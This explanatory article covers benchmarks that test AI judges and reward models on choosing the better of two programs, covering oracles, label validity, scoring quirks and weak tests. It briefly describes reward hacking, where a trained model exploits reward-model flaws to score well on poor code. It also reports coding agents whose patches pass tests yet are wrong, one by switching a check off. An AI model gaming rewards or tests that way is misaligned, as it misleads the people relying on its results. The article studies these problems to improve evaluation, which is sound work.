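# Judging which of two programs is better: automatic oracles and human agreement in code-quality benchmarks

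## What it takes to say that one program is better than another

A pairwise code benchmark is a collection of programming tasks, each with two candidate programs and an answer key that marks one as better. Researchers use such benchmarks to measure how often a judge picks the better program. The judge is usually an AI language model, but it can also be a person. The benchmarks matter because language models now write more code than people can read, and the laboratories that build the models need an automatic way to tell good code from bad. The answer key can come from a tool that runs or scans the programs, from people who compare them, or from another model.

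### One pair, two answers

Suppose a programmer needs a function that takes a whole number, zero or larger, and reports whether it is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). Here are two candidates in Python:

```python
# Program A
def is_power_of_two(n):
    p = 1
    while p < n:
        p = p * 2
    return p == n

# Program B
def is_power_of_two(n):
    return (n & (n - 1)) == 0
```

Program A checks whether n is a power of two by starting at 1, doubling until it reaches or passes n, and checking whether the result equals n. For n = 1,000,000 that takes twenty doublings. Program B does the same check with one subtraction, one bitwise AND and one comparison. It works because a power of two in binary is a 1 followed by zeros, and subtracting one turns that into a 0 followed by ones. For example, eight is 1000 and seven is 0111. They have no 1 in the same place, so the AND gives zero.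 For any other positive number, the two share at least one 1, so the result isn't zero.

Program B also has a bug. When n is 0, the AND gives zero again, so the function returns True, although zero is not a power of two. *Bit Twiddling Hacks* (Anderson, 1997), a collection of such shortcuts for C, includes a warning about this case with the one-line test. Project Nayuki's *Some bit-twiddling functions explained* shows a slow loop beside a corrected one-line version that first checks that the number is above zero.

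A is better on correctness, B is better on speed, and they tie on security. Developers would differ on which one they prefer. Somebody who knows that zero never reaches this function may well take B, while somebody writing a library for strangers should take A. Anyone who knows the repair would want neither, but a pairwise comparison doesn't offer that option.

The two functions form a *program pair*, two candidate programs for the same instruction. The *criterion* is the quality on which they are compared. The *label* is the answer that the benchmark counts as right for that pair on that criterion, and the *judge* is the person or system that has to find it. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) define the task similarly in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. The judge receives an instruction, two programs and, optionally, a criterion, and chooses one program. Their experiments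 suggest that judges can do worse without the criterion. When they deleted it from the prompt for two models they had trained as judges, accuracy on pairs that differed in security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other.

*Accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the labelled program. Some judges answer that the two programs are equal, and Liu and colleagues give half a point for that, so with c correct choices and t declared ties out of N pairs,

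accuracy = (c + t/2) / N.

Accuracy measures only agreement with the labels, so a judge who picks the better program loses the point if the label is wrong. A judge who flips a coin scores about 50%, and so does a judge who calls every pair a tie.

### Why anyone tests judges of code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can stand in for a human reviewer, using 26 models and 5,352 pairs of candidate programs, bug repairs and unit tests. The judging model reads the task and both candidates, then picks the better one without running anything. If it does this well, developers can generate several programs for one task and keep the one the judge picks, without setting up an environment to run them. In mid-2025 the best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82% accuracy, while several models that answer without a long reasoning step stayed below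 60%. The paper also tried showing the judge one program at a time and asking for a score from one to five. About half of those comparisons ended in ties, which is a practical reason to show the judge both programs together.

The other reason is training. Developers train a *reward model* to score outputs, then use its scores to rank candidate answers or to train a second model. The second model learns to produce whatever scores well, so it can exploit any flaw in the reward model to earn high scores for code that isn't good. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that a reward model's training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes will do in use. Developers therefore want to test the reward model on pairs with known answers before they use it to train another model.

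Paul and colleagues also note that developers who train models to write code mostly reward them for passing tests, and that the older benchmarks for reward models contain only pairs of working and buggy Python programs. The choice of criterion matters because a reward model can do well on those benchmarks and still be of no use for judging speed, memory use, readability or security.

### Oracles and the oracle problem

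In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for telling whether a program behaves correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The simplest oracle is a list of inputs with their expected outputs, such as True for 8 and False for 6 and 0. Another is a trusted reference program that computes the expected outputs.

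Barr and colleagues measure oracles against the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases. D(a) means "the oracle accepts behaviour a", and G(a) means "behaviour a is acceptable". An oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts anything wrong. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects anything right. In general, no oracle is both. The same two failures can occur when someone takes the result as a verdict on a whole program. For example, a test suite that tries every n from 1 to 1,000 will accept Program B even though B is wrong.

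Testers often have no easy way to know what the right output is, which is called the *oracle problem*. In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, programs she called non-testable because people write them to find an answer that nobody has yet, such as a simulation of next month's weather. Testers have found partial solutions. One is to compare the program with a version written independently by a second team, which Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. Programs A and B could serve as pseudo-oracles for each other. When both are run on every number from 0 to 1,000, they disagree only at zero, which proves that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. Testers can also check a relation that must hold between outputs. For example, they can check that a program's results for e to the power 0.3 and e to the power −0.3 multiply to 1 without knowing the correct value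 of either.

When all such devices fail, the tester has to look at the output and decide. Barr and colleagues count this as a human oracle, and Liu and colleagues likewise list "human agreement" among their benchmark's oracles. A narrower sense is more useful for comparing kinds of label. In this sense, an *oracle* is a procedure that decides, without asking a person about the case in hand, whether a program has a property or which of two programs has more of it. People still write the tests and choose the rules, but they don't look at each program. The property can be something other than correctness, since Barr and colleagues allow an oracle to observe anything measurable about a run, including the time it takes and the power it draws.

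Automatic oracles also differ in whether they run the code. An oracle that runs a program can check its behavior, but only on the chosen inputs and only if the program will run. Liu and colleagues list the usual obstacles to running code as incomplete code, dependence on particular software versions, and the need for special hardware. Paul and colleagues add that self-contained, runnable code is rare in real repositories, so these oracles cover an unrepresentative sample of what programmers write. *Static analysis* examines the text of a program without running it, usually by matching rules for known weaknesses. It can handle fragments that won't run and check parts of a program that no test exercises. But Paul and colleagues note that its rules mostly describe surface patterns, and it misses weaknesses that depend on the surrounding software or on what happens at run time. People and language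 models can judge code with or without running it, though a model acting as judge normally only reads it.

### Where labels come from

Benchmark makers can get their labels from an automatic oracle, human annotators or another model. CodePrefBench, built by Liu and colleagues, uses automatic oracles (tests, instruction counts and a static analyser) for three of its criteria and agreement among developers for the fourth.

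Automatic oracles are attractive because their verdicts depend on the program rather than on anyone's opinion of it. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, call a program good if it passes every unit test that comes with the problem and bad if it fails any, and they pair one good program with one bad one. But an oracle covers only properties that someone has found a way to check, which leaves out whether a function is pleasant to maintain, and it works only on programs that meet its conditions.

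Human annotators can answer that sort of question because they can weigh readability, fit with the request and common sense without a written rule for each. The reward-model benchmark in *BigCodeArena* (2025) uses about 4,700 human votes. But careful human labels are slow and expensive. In Liu and colleagues' study, developers took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, and each pair needed three developers. Annotators also disagree, sometimes because one has made a mistake and sometimes because both programs have merits.

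A model's opinion costs far less than a developer's, and a model can read incomplete code in almost any programming language. Liu and colleagues used models to label their training data, though not their benchmark. A small language model drafted programs, a larger one criticised and rewrote them, and the rewritten version was counted as the better of the two. But a model has biases of its own, possibly including a bias towards its own work. The larger model passed 17.9% of the small model's drafts as needing no revision, while the small model passed 27.2% of its own drafts. Liu and colleagues read this as self-bias, which may be right, though a weaker critic could also overlook more faults. Labelling errors are a greater danger in a benchmark than in training data, because a judge that makes the same errors as the labelling model will score well because of them.

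### Reliable labels and valid labels

Reliability and validity are different properties of a label. A label is *reliable* if the same procedure gives the same answer on another day, with another annotator, or with the two programs in the opposite order. It is *valid* if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea of validity for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks, defining construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark's makers set out to measure. It reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence about construct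 validity.

Language-model judges are the clearest examples of unreliability. Jiang and colleagues showed judges the same pairs in both orders, and the accuracy of some judges changed by as much as 14% depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. If such a model produced the labels, swapping the programs within each pair would change some of them.

Perfect consistency is no cure. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on whether they could predict which of two AI suggestions a developer had chosen, in autocompletion, in code editing and in chat. Two of the judges were reward models, and these gave the same verdict in either order, every time. Their agreement with the developers ranged from 45.8% to 60.8%, where guessing gives 50%. As a measure of what developers prefer they were completely repeatable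 and close to worthless. (The developers' choices are a slightly shaky yardstick themselves. On samples of 30 pairs, the majority of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice between 66.7% and 83.3% of the time.)

Automatic oracles can also be reliable but invalid, and this is easier to overlook because their output looks solid. Programs A and B get the same result on the test suite that runs from 1 to 1,000 every time, on any machine. That makes the suite a reliable measure of correctness, but not a valid one. Adding a test for n = 0 would fix this, but someone has to think of including it. Operation counts are also repeatable, but they may not be a valid measure of speed. Anderson warns that his own counts only approximate the time a processor takes.

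Repeating a measurement reduces random error but doesn't make up for missing test cases. Timing the same program on a busy computer gives a different result each run, but each result still measures time, and the average settles over many runs. If the tests cover only inputs from 1 to 1,000, they won't reveal a bug that occurs only at zero, however many times they are run.

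## Two benchmarks of program pairs: CodePrefBench and Themis-CodeRewardBench

CodePrefBench contains 1,364 pairs of Python programs, of which 660 compare correctness, 352 efficiency, 207 security and 145 general preference. Liu and colleagues built most of it from existing benchmarks that test how well models write code. Those benchmarks already had tasks, tests, and good and bad solutions, so they still had to choose two solutions for a task and establish which one is better. Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues released in May 2026, is more than six times as large and covers eight programming languages. Many of its labels come from the record of changes developers have made to their own code, a source CodePrefBench doesn't use.

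### Where CodePrefBench gets its pairs

The correctness pairs come from 542 small tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections from the EvalPlus project, which adds many tests to older benchmarks. Liu and colleagues paired each task's human-written reference solution with up to two model solutions that had failed the tests. There are fewer than the maximum of 1,084 pairs because they had no failed solutions for some easy tasks.

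The efficiency pairs come from EvalPerf, which has 121 tasks with inputs demanding enough to show differences in speed. Each task has several correct solutions written by language models, ordered from fastest to slowest. The pairs are drawn from that list at a step size of three, apparently to avoid comparing close neighbours. The better program is the one that executes fewer machine instructions on the test input.

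The security pairs start from 351 Python weaknesses that static analysers had found for CyberSecEval, a benchmark of insecure code. Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to repair each one, then ran the analysers again to check that the repair had worked. This produced 207 pairs, each containing a vulnerable program and its repaired version.

The labels for the other 145 pairs come from developers instead of an automatic oracle. For each of 309 tasks from two recent coding benchmarks, LBPP and BigCodeBench-Hard, the researchers drew eight solutions from one model, DeepSeek V2. They kept the two with the largest edit distance, which is the number of small edits needed to turn one text into the other. Three developers then chose the program they would use, and the researchers dropped pairs with conflicting choices. Choosing by edit distance guarantees that the two programs look different,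 but they can still be about equally good.

### Ties, order and comments

Liu and colleagues left ties out of CodePrefBench because they wanted clear-cut pairs. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark can't show whether a judge would recognise that two programs are equally good or invent a difference between them. That would matter to a developer who wants to rank many answers from one model, since a lot of them will probably be near-ties.

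They also shuffled the programs evenly, so a judge who always picks the first one scores about 50%. But shuffling doesn't show which judges are inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This doubles the number of judgments but seems worth it, because Mittal and colleagues concluded that much of the error of language-model judges comes from sensitivity to order, and not only from disagreement with the developers.

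Liu and colleagues deleted all comments from the three sets with automatic oracles, because a comment can't change what a program does. To measure the effect of leaving comments in, they tested two judges that they had trained on code without comments. Correctness accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for a judge based on Mistral Nemo, and from 59.5% to 53.3% for one based on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on efficiency and security changed by less than two points. They suggest that good-looking comments mislead models into favoring faulty code. When they retrained the judges on code with comments, the first dropped to 52.1% on correctness, while the second rose slightly to 60.5% but lost 12.6 points on security.

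Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Their judges did better when they saw a model's full response, with its comments and explanations. One possible reason is that models wrote both programs in each pair, so comments could appear in either one. In CodePrefBench's correctness set, people wrote the correct programs and models wrote only the wrong ones. If the models comment more than those people did, most of the comments would be in the wrong programs. This is a guess, and the difference could also come from the judges, since Jiang and colleagues tested larger and newer ones.

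### The 2024 scores and the effect of half credit

The scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2024 are now history, since the models are several generations old. This selection shows accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 99.5 | 71.7 |
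| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 79.9 | 98.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 52.4 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.5 | 66.6 | 78.5 | 58.3 |

Correctness was the hardest of the three oracle-labelled criteria for the models. The best model scored 68.9%, and small models did no better than guessing. The developers in the human baseline did much better than the models on correctness, but not on the other two criteria. In one pair, both programs are meant to extend a string into the shortest possible palindrome, and they differ in the direction of a single search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the wrong program because it misjudged what the search would find. DeepSeek V2.5 made the same choice because it predicted an index error that can't happen.

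This weakness also appeared outside CodePrefBench. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from about the same period to judge single functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct. Models that reason at length before answering have since improved a lot. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the coding pairs of JudgeBench, an older benchmark, and they had to build harder pairs to lower its score. A current model would very likely beat 68.9%.

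The security column has scores near 99% next to scores that look like guessing, and most of the gap comes from the scoring rule. The general-purpose models answer in prose, and a script searches the answer for a verdict. An answer in which it finds none gets the same half point as a declared tie. The published results include how much of each score comes from this half credit. For Gemma-2-9B on security it is 47.3 of the 52.7 points, which works out as 11 right answers, 196 undecided ones and no wrong ones:

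(11 + 196/2) / 207 = 52.7%.

A judge who answered every pair and got 98 of them wrong would have the same score. Liu and colleagues' text gives the undecided share as 47.3%, but they list 73.9% of ties among the developers as 37.0 points, so the 47.3% must be half the actual share. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 91 pairs right and 3 wrong, and left 113 undecided. The prompt had asked for a definite answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reluctance to decide could be a deliberate safety feature, to avoid helping people who disguise an attack as a question about code.

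Half credit also affects the paper's main result, that training on its synthetic data improves a model's accuracy by up to 28.8% in relative terms. *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*, a later version by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the same number. That gain was for Gemma-2-9B, whose average over the three oracle-labelled sets rose from 60.1% to 77.4%. Its security score rose by 43.9 points, while correctness and efficiency rose by 4.6 and 3.6. So about five sixths of the gain came from teaching the model to choose a program on security, where it had rarely chosen the wrong one.

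The newest scores on some of these pairs, from 2026, are for reward models. Paul and colleagues included 173 of the 207 security pairs in their own benchmark, with new instructions. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward got 60.1% and Athene-RM-70B got 80.9%. AceCodeRM-7B, a model trained specifically on code, got 46.2%. All three scores are well below the 99.5% reached on the security pairs two years earlier. Pairs that are almost solved for one kind of judge can therefore still be hard for reward models, which typically score one program at a time, without seeing the alternative. Most of these models also had no training in weighing security in particular.

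### Pairs that give the answer away

A judge can score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason even if every label is right. In all 660 correctness pairs of CodePrefBench, a person wrote the right program and a model wrote the wrong one. A judge could therefore get every pair right by recognizing and choosing the human-written program, without understanding what either program does. Conversely, a judge that prefers model-written code might get pairs wrong that it would otherwise get right. Liu and colleagues didn't test for either effect, so these are risks in the design, not demonstrated faults.

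Memory is a second possible shortcut. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Riddell and colleagues, which found close matches for 63.4% of HumanEval's reference solutions and 50.8% of MBPP's in the Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. A judge may therefore have seen the correct program in a pair during training but not the incorrect one. Liu and colleagues found close matches in their own training data for at most 1.7% of the better programs, but they didn't check the data used earlier to train the underlying models. The low scores of 2024 suggest that models at the time gained little from either shortcut. A newer judge with a much higher score would need closer examination.

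In the security set, GPT-4o wrote every better program, so style is again a possible clue. Some of the repairs are also simple substitutions. One replaces SHA-1, an older hash function that is no longer safe, with SHA-256. Another uses `subprocess.run` instead of `os.popen`, which lets an attacker inject commands into a shell. A judge with a list of suspicious names could solve pairs like these. Since a static analyser also works largely by matching known patterns, this shortcut would give nearly the same answers as the labels. A score of 99.5% is good evidence that a model can recognise common weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it could find an unfamiliar one.

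The instruction can also interfere with the comparison. CyberSecEval's original instructions describe the insecure code. One asks for a "SHA1 hash", and DeepSeek V2.5 chose the insecure program for that task, which matched the request. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more general instructions that fit both programs.

The efficiency and human-preference sets don't have the authorship problem, because models wrote both programs in each pair. Jiang and colleagues also used models to write both programs in their pairs, but they found that judges' accuracy varied with which model had written the programs. Judges evidently respond to which model wrote the code, or to something correlated with that, such as how subtle the model's mistakes are.

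There are two ways to look for shortcuts of this kind, though the available examples concern general text. One is to ignore the judge and search the pairs themselves for surface features that predict the label. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general preferences. It uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label when a feature is present with the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the feature doesn't help predict the label. In the safety subset, the odds ratio for apologetic refusals was 161. In another subset, the odds ratio for length alone was 2. In a third, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that the subset has no shortcuts or that it has one the candidate features couldn't capture.

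The other way is to change the surface of a program and see whether the judge changes its mind. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models. Let R(x, y) be the score that the model gives to answer y for instruction x. The margin on a pair is

m = R(x, better) − R(x, worse).

The method changes the formatting, length or tone of the better answer but keeps its content, then recomputes the margin. If the new margin is below zero, a surface change has flipped the preference. Code suits this test because an oracle can confirm that the rewritten program's label is still correct. For CodePrefBench's correctness set, a researcher could have a model rewrite the human solutions in its own style, rerun the tests, and measure how much the judges' accuracy changes.

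### How Themis-CodeRewardBench uses commits

Paul and colleagues compare programs on five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. The 8,866 pairs come from 13 datasets and are in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Twelve of the datasets already existed, including EvalPerf and CodePrefBench's security set. Automatic oracles labeled many of these. One contains fast and slow C++ solutions whose speeds were measured in an emulator, and another contains Python solutions that researchers ran to see which was faster. Other datasets contain bugs that people inserted by hand.

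These datasets left large gaps, especially for the criteria beyond correctness. To fill them, Paul and colleagues mined commits. A commit is a recorded change to a project's files, usually with a short message about its purpose. If a developer changed a file to make it more readable, the old and new versions form a pair, and the new version gets the label "better". No oracle has to measure readability, and nobody has to hire annotators. The procedure has five steps:

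1. Search public, openly licensed projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for commits that change a single file. The search skips commits with empty messages such as "wip" or "stuff".
2. For each criterion, train a small classifier to pick out relevant commits. Its training examples come from searches for terms such as "memory leak", "refactor" or "sql injection".
3. Keep commits from June 2019 to January 2021 that were part of a merged pull request, which is a proposed change that the project accepted. Discard any that the project later reversed, and any from projects with fewer than 15 stars, 5 contributors or 10 reported issues.
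4. Have several language models read both versions and rate the change from 1 to 5 on how far it improves the criterion and how little else it does. Discard changes with several purposes or no clear one.
5. Have a model write an instruction that either version could answer, in the style of, say, a search query or a course assignment.

The prompt for the last step requires that a developer be equally likely to write either version. This guards against the kind of mismatch that CyberSecEval's "SHA1 hash" instruction caused.

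The commits yielded 3,455 pairs, or 39% of the benchmark. They supply a small share of the correctness and speed pairs, but 78% of the security pairs, 87% of the memory pairs and 91% of the readability pairs. The scores on those last three criteria mostly measure agreement with commits.

### What a commit label assumes

A commit label is correct only if the developer's change worked. The mining procedure doesn't run the code, so a commit meant to speed up a program can get an efficiency label even if it made the program slower. Liu and colleagues also used commits, but only as training data, where wrong labels do less harm. They also made the weaker claim that code is "oftentimes" better after a change.

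Paul and colleagues count a merged pull request as implicit human validation. The merge is some evidence, since the project accepted the change and didn't reverse it. But a reviewer can accept a change without comparing the two versions on a stated criterion, and may merge a commit because it is harmless or because the contributor is reliable. The judgment that the new version is better comes from the person who wrote it.

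The ratings in step 4 should remove many bad labels, but they also make the selection of human judgements depend on models. In an example from Liu and colleagues' own filtering, a developer had wrapped an import statement so that a program could still start without an optional package. The filtering model discarded the commit as a minor change that didn't clearly improve the code, although the change prevents a crash. If the filters behind Themis-CodeRewardBench make similar mistakes, the remaining pairs are those on which developers and language models agree, and judges that resemble the filtering models will score higher than they should.

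Authorship is much less of a clue in commit pairs than in CodePrefBench's correctness set, because people wrote both versions for the same project. But a judge could still learn to recognise the newer version. Later code may tend to contain more checks or helper functions, and a judge that rewards those features will often match the label. This may do little harm for security, since an added check is often the point of the change. A readability commit, however, may only make a file match one project's house style.

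### How reward models do beyond correctness

Paul and colleagues tested 45 existing reward models on the benchmark, along with their own series, Themis-RM. The table gives the best score among the existing models on each criterion, in per cent. Nvidia's Nemotron model scored highest on the first criterion and Athene-RM-70B on the other four.

| Criterion | Pairs | From commits | Best existing model | Themis-RM-32B |
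|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 825 | 89 | 94 |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 238 | 67 | 85 |
| Memory efficiency | 289 | 252 | 77 | 95 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 | 75 | 88 |
| Security | 991 | 769 | 78 | 95 |

They call current reward models "largely unusable" for criteria such as efficiency and security, and say the scores are often no better than random. This is fair for many of the models. AceMath-72B-RM, for example, gets 85% on correctness but only 53% on memory and 56% on security. But it is too harsh on the best models. Athene-RM-70B is well above chance on every criterion, although speed is the weakest even for that model.

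The published overall averages understate the problem because they weight every pair equally, and correctness accounts for 54% of the pairs. Nemotron's average is 78%, but it would be 71% if each criterion had equal weight.

Some scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that writes out its rating as text, got 6.9% on memory. Paul and colleagues attribute such scores to the coarse scale of these ratings. The ratings often tie, and the scores suggest that ties count as wrong on Themis-CodeRewardBench. Under CodePrefBench's rule of half credit for ties, the same model would probably score near 50%, so scores for such models aren't comparable between the two benchmarks.

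An 8-billion-parameter Themis model learned little about speed when trained only on correctness pairs. It scored 90% on correctness but 59% on execution efficiency and 62% on readability. The version trained on all five criteria scored 84% on efficiency and 86% on readability. It averaged 89.8% when the prompt named only the relevant criterion and 88.2% when the prompt listed all five.

Even the correctness scores of existing models depend heavily on the kind of pair. Nemotron gets 98.6% on HumanEvalPack, where people planted bugs in short textbook-style solutions, and 75.8% on bug fixes from commits. Ordinary commits may be harder to judge. Their labels may also contain more errors, but that can't account for most of the gap, because Themis-RM-32B agrees with the labels on 93.2% of the same pairs.

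Deliberate tricks lower existing models' accuracy more. Paul and colleagues also used a separate set of correct and incorrect programs modified to fool a judge. Athene-RM-70B, which gets 88% on the ordinary correctness pairs, got 52% to 54% on this set, depending on the programming language, while Themis-RM-32B got 81% to 83%. Athene-RM-70B's large drop isn't purely an effect of the tricks, because the programs also differ from those in the main benchmark.

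The lead of the Themis models needs some care, because their training data included about 127,000 commit pairs from the same mining procedure. Those pairs came from other projects and earlier years, so the models hadn't seen the answers. They had seen the same kind of label, though, and could have learned whatever regularities come with it. A fair check is to look at pairs with labels from elsewhere. On security the models pass: Themis-RM-32B gets 94.0% on the commits and 96.0% on the pairs from CodePrefBench, where a static analyser decided. (Its training data also included many model-written security fixes, which resemble those pairs.)

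On readability, Themis-RM-32B gets 90.2% on the commits but only 59.4% on 128 pairs from NoFunEval, an older dataset whose maintainability fixes were verified by CodeQL, a static analyser. The smallest Themis model does slightly better on those pairs, at 65.6%, and most existing models are close to 50%. With only 128 pairs, a score of 59.4% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The models may have learned what a tidying commit looks like without learning much about maintainable code. CodeQL's rules may also be a poor measure of maintainability, and the commits a better one.

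## Correctness judged by running tests

A test is valid if the task allows its input and the expected output is correct. A program that fails even one valid test is wrong, but passing a valid test proves only that the program is right for that input. Researchers who study automatic program repair therefore call a program that passes all its tests *plausible*.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a bug shows on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

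(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a bug appears on 1 input in 1,000, ten random tests miss it 99% of the time and 1,000 tests miss it 37% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

Good testers don't choose inputs at random, though. The one-line power-of-two function from the first section is wrong only at zero. A tester who thinks to try zero finds the bug with one test, whereas a million random draws from the four billion or so numbers that fit in 32 bits would have about a 0.02% chance of including zero.

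Passing tests is also weaker evidence of correctness if someone kept revising the program until it passed. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models repaired code with the help of model-written tests. Of the 229 first attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed those tests, 50 (22%) failed a second set hidden from the model. After further revision against the visible tests, 251 programs passed them, but 64 of those (25%) failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 33% to 36%. Both increases were small, but the failure rates were already high before the further revision.

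### How EvalPlus enlarged the test suites

HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per task. One task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly and then turned them into a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. It passed all the original tests anyway. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, use this case to introduce EvalPlus, the tool that later supplied CodePrefBench's correctness pairs. It generates new tests as follows:

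1. Show ChatGPT the task's reference solution and a few existing inputs, and ask for more difficult ones. This gives about 30 new inputs per task.
2. Mutate these inputs according to their type. A whole number goes up or down by one, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list gains, loses or repeats an item. The results go back into the pool for more mutation, up to about 1,000 additional inputs.
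3. Discard inputs that the task doesn't allow. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote the conditions by hand as checks such as `assert n > 0`.
4. Run the reference solution and the candidate program on every remaining input. The candidate fails if any output differs.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task. The researchers also made a small version with 16 tests per task, chosen to cover the same branches of the code, catch the same planted bugs and reject the same incorrect model-written programs as the full set. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests, 76.2% on the full set and 78.0% on the small one, so the small set produced most of the drop in score.

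The usual score on these benchmarks is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs that a model writes for a task passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k programs come from the failing ones. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 66%. A high pass@10 is of little use to a developer who can't tell which of the ten programs is right, and picking it out is the job of a judge.

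The new tests lowered almost every score. These are percentages for one program per task:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The ranking also changed. Two open models that had been no better than ChatGPT overtook it, WizardCoder by only two tasks out of 164 and Phind by six.

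Step 4 works only if the reference solution is right, and the researchers found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 references. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One reference for checking whether a date is valid was missing a pair of brackets, so it rejected the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests had exposed this. If EvalPlus had used that reference to produce expected outputs, correct programs would have failed. The researchers therefore rewrote and tested the references first.

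They later did the same for MBPP, another collection of small Python tasks. The average number of tests per task rose from 3.1 to 108.5, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*. Some of the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong, so the EvalPlus project removed the affected tasks in an update, cutting the benchmark from 399 tasks to 378. The project told users to expect scores about four points higher, partly because of other improvements to the oracle in the same update.

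### Wrong programs that pass

Since 2023, most of the work on test quality has concerned SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a coding agent a real problem report and asks for a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. The tests come from the developers' own fix. Some fail before the fix and must pass after it, and others must pass both before and after. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen out tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions, then published a subset of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench doesn't compare pairs of programs, but its test results are the same kind of evidence used to label programs as correct or incorrect.

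*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of these patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. In one case, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch turned the check off in the affected mode, which removed the false error but also made the library accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

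A difference in behavior is not always an error, because the task may not specify that behavior. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The real figure is probably higher, because the estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong. But it extrapolates from a small sample, and Wu and colleagues prefer to report only the raw counts.

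Two later projects, both led by Boxi Yu, added tests to the benchmark. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write them and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. One task required a plotting library to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs, and an agent's patch passed it but raised an error when only one input had missing values.

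They also found mistakes in the script that reads test results from a log. It couldn't handle results that ran over two lines, and in one task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected script, 79 patches that had counted as passing turned out to have failed. Wu and colleagues recall an odder example from an early study of program repair, in which the patched program was the PHP interpreter and was used in running its own tests.

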